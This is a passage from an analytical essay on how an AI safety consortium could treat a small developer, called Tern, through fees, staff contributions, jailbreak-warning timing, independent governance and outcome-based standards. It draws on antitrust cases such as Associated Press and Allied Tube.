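The consortium could also ask members to contribute staff in proportion to their size. If every member lent 2% of its safety staff to joint work, a leader with 500 would send 10 people and Tern would send one person about a third of the time. Tern would contribute little in absolute terms but would have less opportunity to free ride.

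Expelling firms that break these rules can raise an antitrust question. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. A consortium of small developers could therefore expel a member with less legal risk than one that included all the leaders.

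Limits on how members use shared information are meant to protect the members with the most to share. The Forum already restricts use to safety and security purposes. Tern also gains from such limits, because a leader that trusts them will probably describe its findings in more detail.

Tern would have difficulty proving that it complies, because the engineer who fixes a jailbreak may also train its next product. If the rules required a separate team of three to handle shared information, that team would take up 20% of Tern's safety staff but only 0.6% of the leader's 500. A simple record of who read each warning would take less staff time, or the consortium could send Tern a ready-made test for the flaw instead of a full account of how the leader found it.

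### Fees scaled to size

Suppose Tern joins six large companies in a consortium that costs $3 million a year to run, the same as the Forum cost in the 2025 financial year. The six have combined AI revenue of $150 billion, of which the leader earns $50 billion.

| | Equal fees | Fees in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tern pays | $429,000 (0.43% of revenue) | $2,000 (0.002%) |
| Leader pays | $429,000 (0.0009%) | $1 million (0.002%) |

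Scaled fees help Tern and cost the leader almost nothing. They would matter more in a consortium with a large research budget, such as SEMATECH, whose minimum fee put off small chip makers. The danger for Tern is that the leader, which would pay a third of the budget, might expect a third of the votes.

A consortium can also scale its members' duties to their size. Anthropic's draft federal bill would regulate only the largest developers, as the company had proposed earlier, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Tern would be exempt because it earns far less than $500 million a year from AI. It makes sense to exempt small firms from paperwork, but a consortium would have less reason to admit them if they didn't have to fix known flaws.

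### Non-members and delayed publication

If the consortium does not admit Tern, it can still warn Tern about flaws in Tern's model. These warnings benefit Tern and its users, and leaders lose little, but laggards inside the group lose part of the advantage they get from membership. If outsiders received everything, members might stop paying. The consortium could reasonably give outsiders urgent warnings and reserve joint research for members.

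The law may sometimes require wider access. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let member newspapers make it hard for their competitors to join and barred members from selling news to outsiders. A consortium of leading developers could face a similar challenge if nobody could compete without its information. Lists of jailbreaks are probably not that valuable, but access to a powerful model might be. AI Central cites an argument that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners exclusive access to its Mythos model for finding security flaws, could violate the Sherman Act.

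Consortium members can also publish their findings after a delay. In this example, Tern needs 30 days to fix a jailbreak after learning of it. Some attackers already know the technique, and the rest learn it when members publish.

| How Tern learns of the jailbreak | Days Tern is exposed | Days exposed after all attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 30 | 30 |
| Publication after 90 days | 120 | 30 |
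| Private warning now, publication after 90 days | 30 | 0 |

Immediate publication informs outsiders, but it also helps attackers, and slow firms need the longest to respond. A private warning followed by publication is best for Tern. The warning would help less if Tern had released an open-weight model, because Tern could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

Attackers gain less from safety training methods, so delaying their publication mostly protects the members' lead. When developers release new models every few months, a nine-month delay would leave Tern a generation or more behind.

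### Independent governance

Members that control a consortium can write rules that suit themselves. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a rival plastic product at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law even though the association had followed its own procedures.

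Tern's influence depends heavily on the voting rule. It has 14% of the votes if each of the seven members gets one vote, but less than 0.1% if votes are proportional to scaled fees. Leaders may refuse equal votes because small firms could outvote them, while fee-based votes would make Tern's membership almost meaningless. One solution is to appoint directors who do not work for any developer, particularly to decide on admission, expulsion and standards.

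Independent directors benefit outsiders most, since nobody else on the board has a reason to consider outsiders' interests. They can also benefit leaders, because a rejected applicant would find it harder to show that its competitors had kept it out. But members might still choose and pay the directors. SAFA, which three leading companies are designing, would be more convincingly independent if someone other than those companies appointed its board.

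### Standards set by outcome or by procedure

A safety standard can specify a result, such as blocking at least 95% of planted malicious instructions, or a procedure, such as having an internal review team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Procedures favour large companies. In the earlier example of the White House Accord's four layers, a developer with 15 safety staff had to assign 8 of them to checking and documentation.

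An outcome standard lets Tern choose the cheapest method that works, including a filter or training technique that a leader has published. It favours any firm with a safe model, whatever the firm's size. It is hard on safety laggards, but they are the firms a standard most needs to change. Whoever chooses the test can favour models like their own, and developers can train a model to pass the test without making it safer in other situations.

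Outcome standards work best for failures that testers can produce repeatedly, such as jailbreaks. Nobody can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe that has never happened, so a consortium has to rely partly on procedural standards for the worst dangers. The consortium could reduce the burden on Tern by paying for a shared auditor and accepting one report in place of several internal reviews.

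The legal risk depends on what happens when a model fails the test. If members have promised not to release it, the standard limits output and a court might treat it like a pause. If the consortium only publishes the result, each company decides whether to release its own model. Publishing is legally safer, and it gives Tern a chance to show customers that its model passed a test that a larger rival's model failed.
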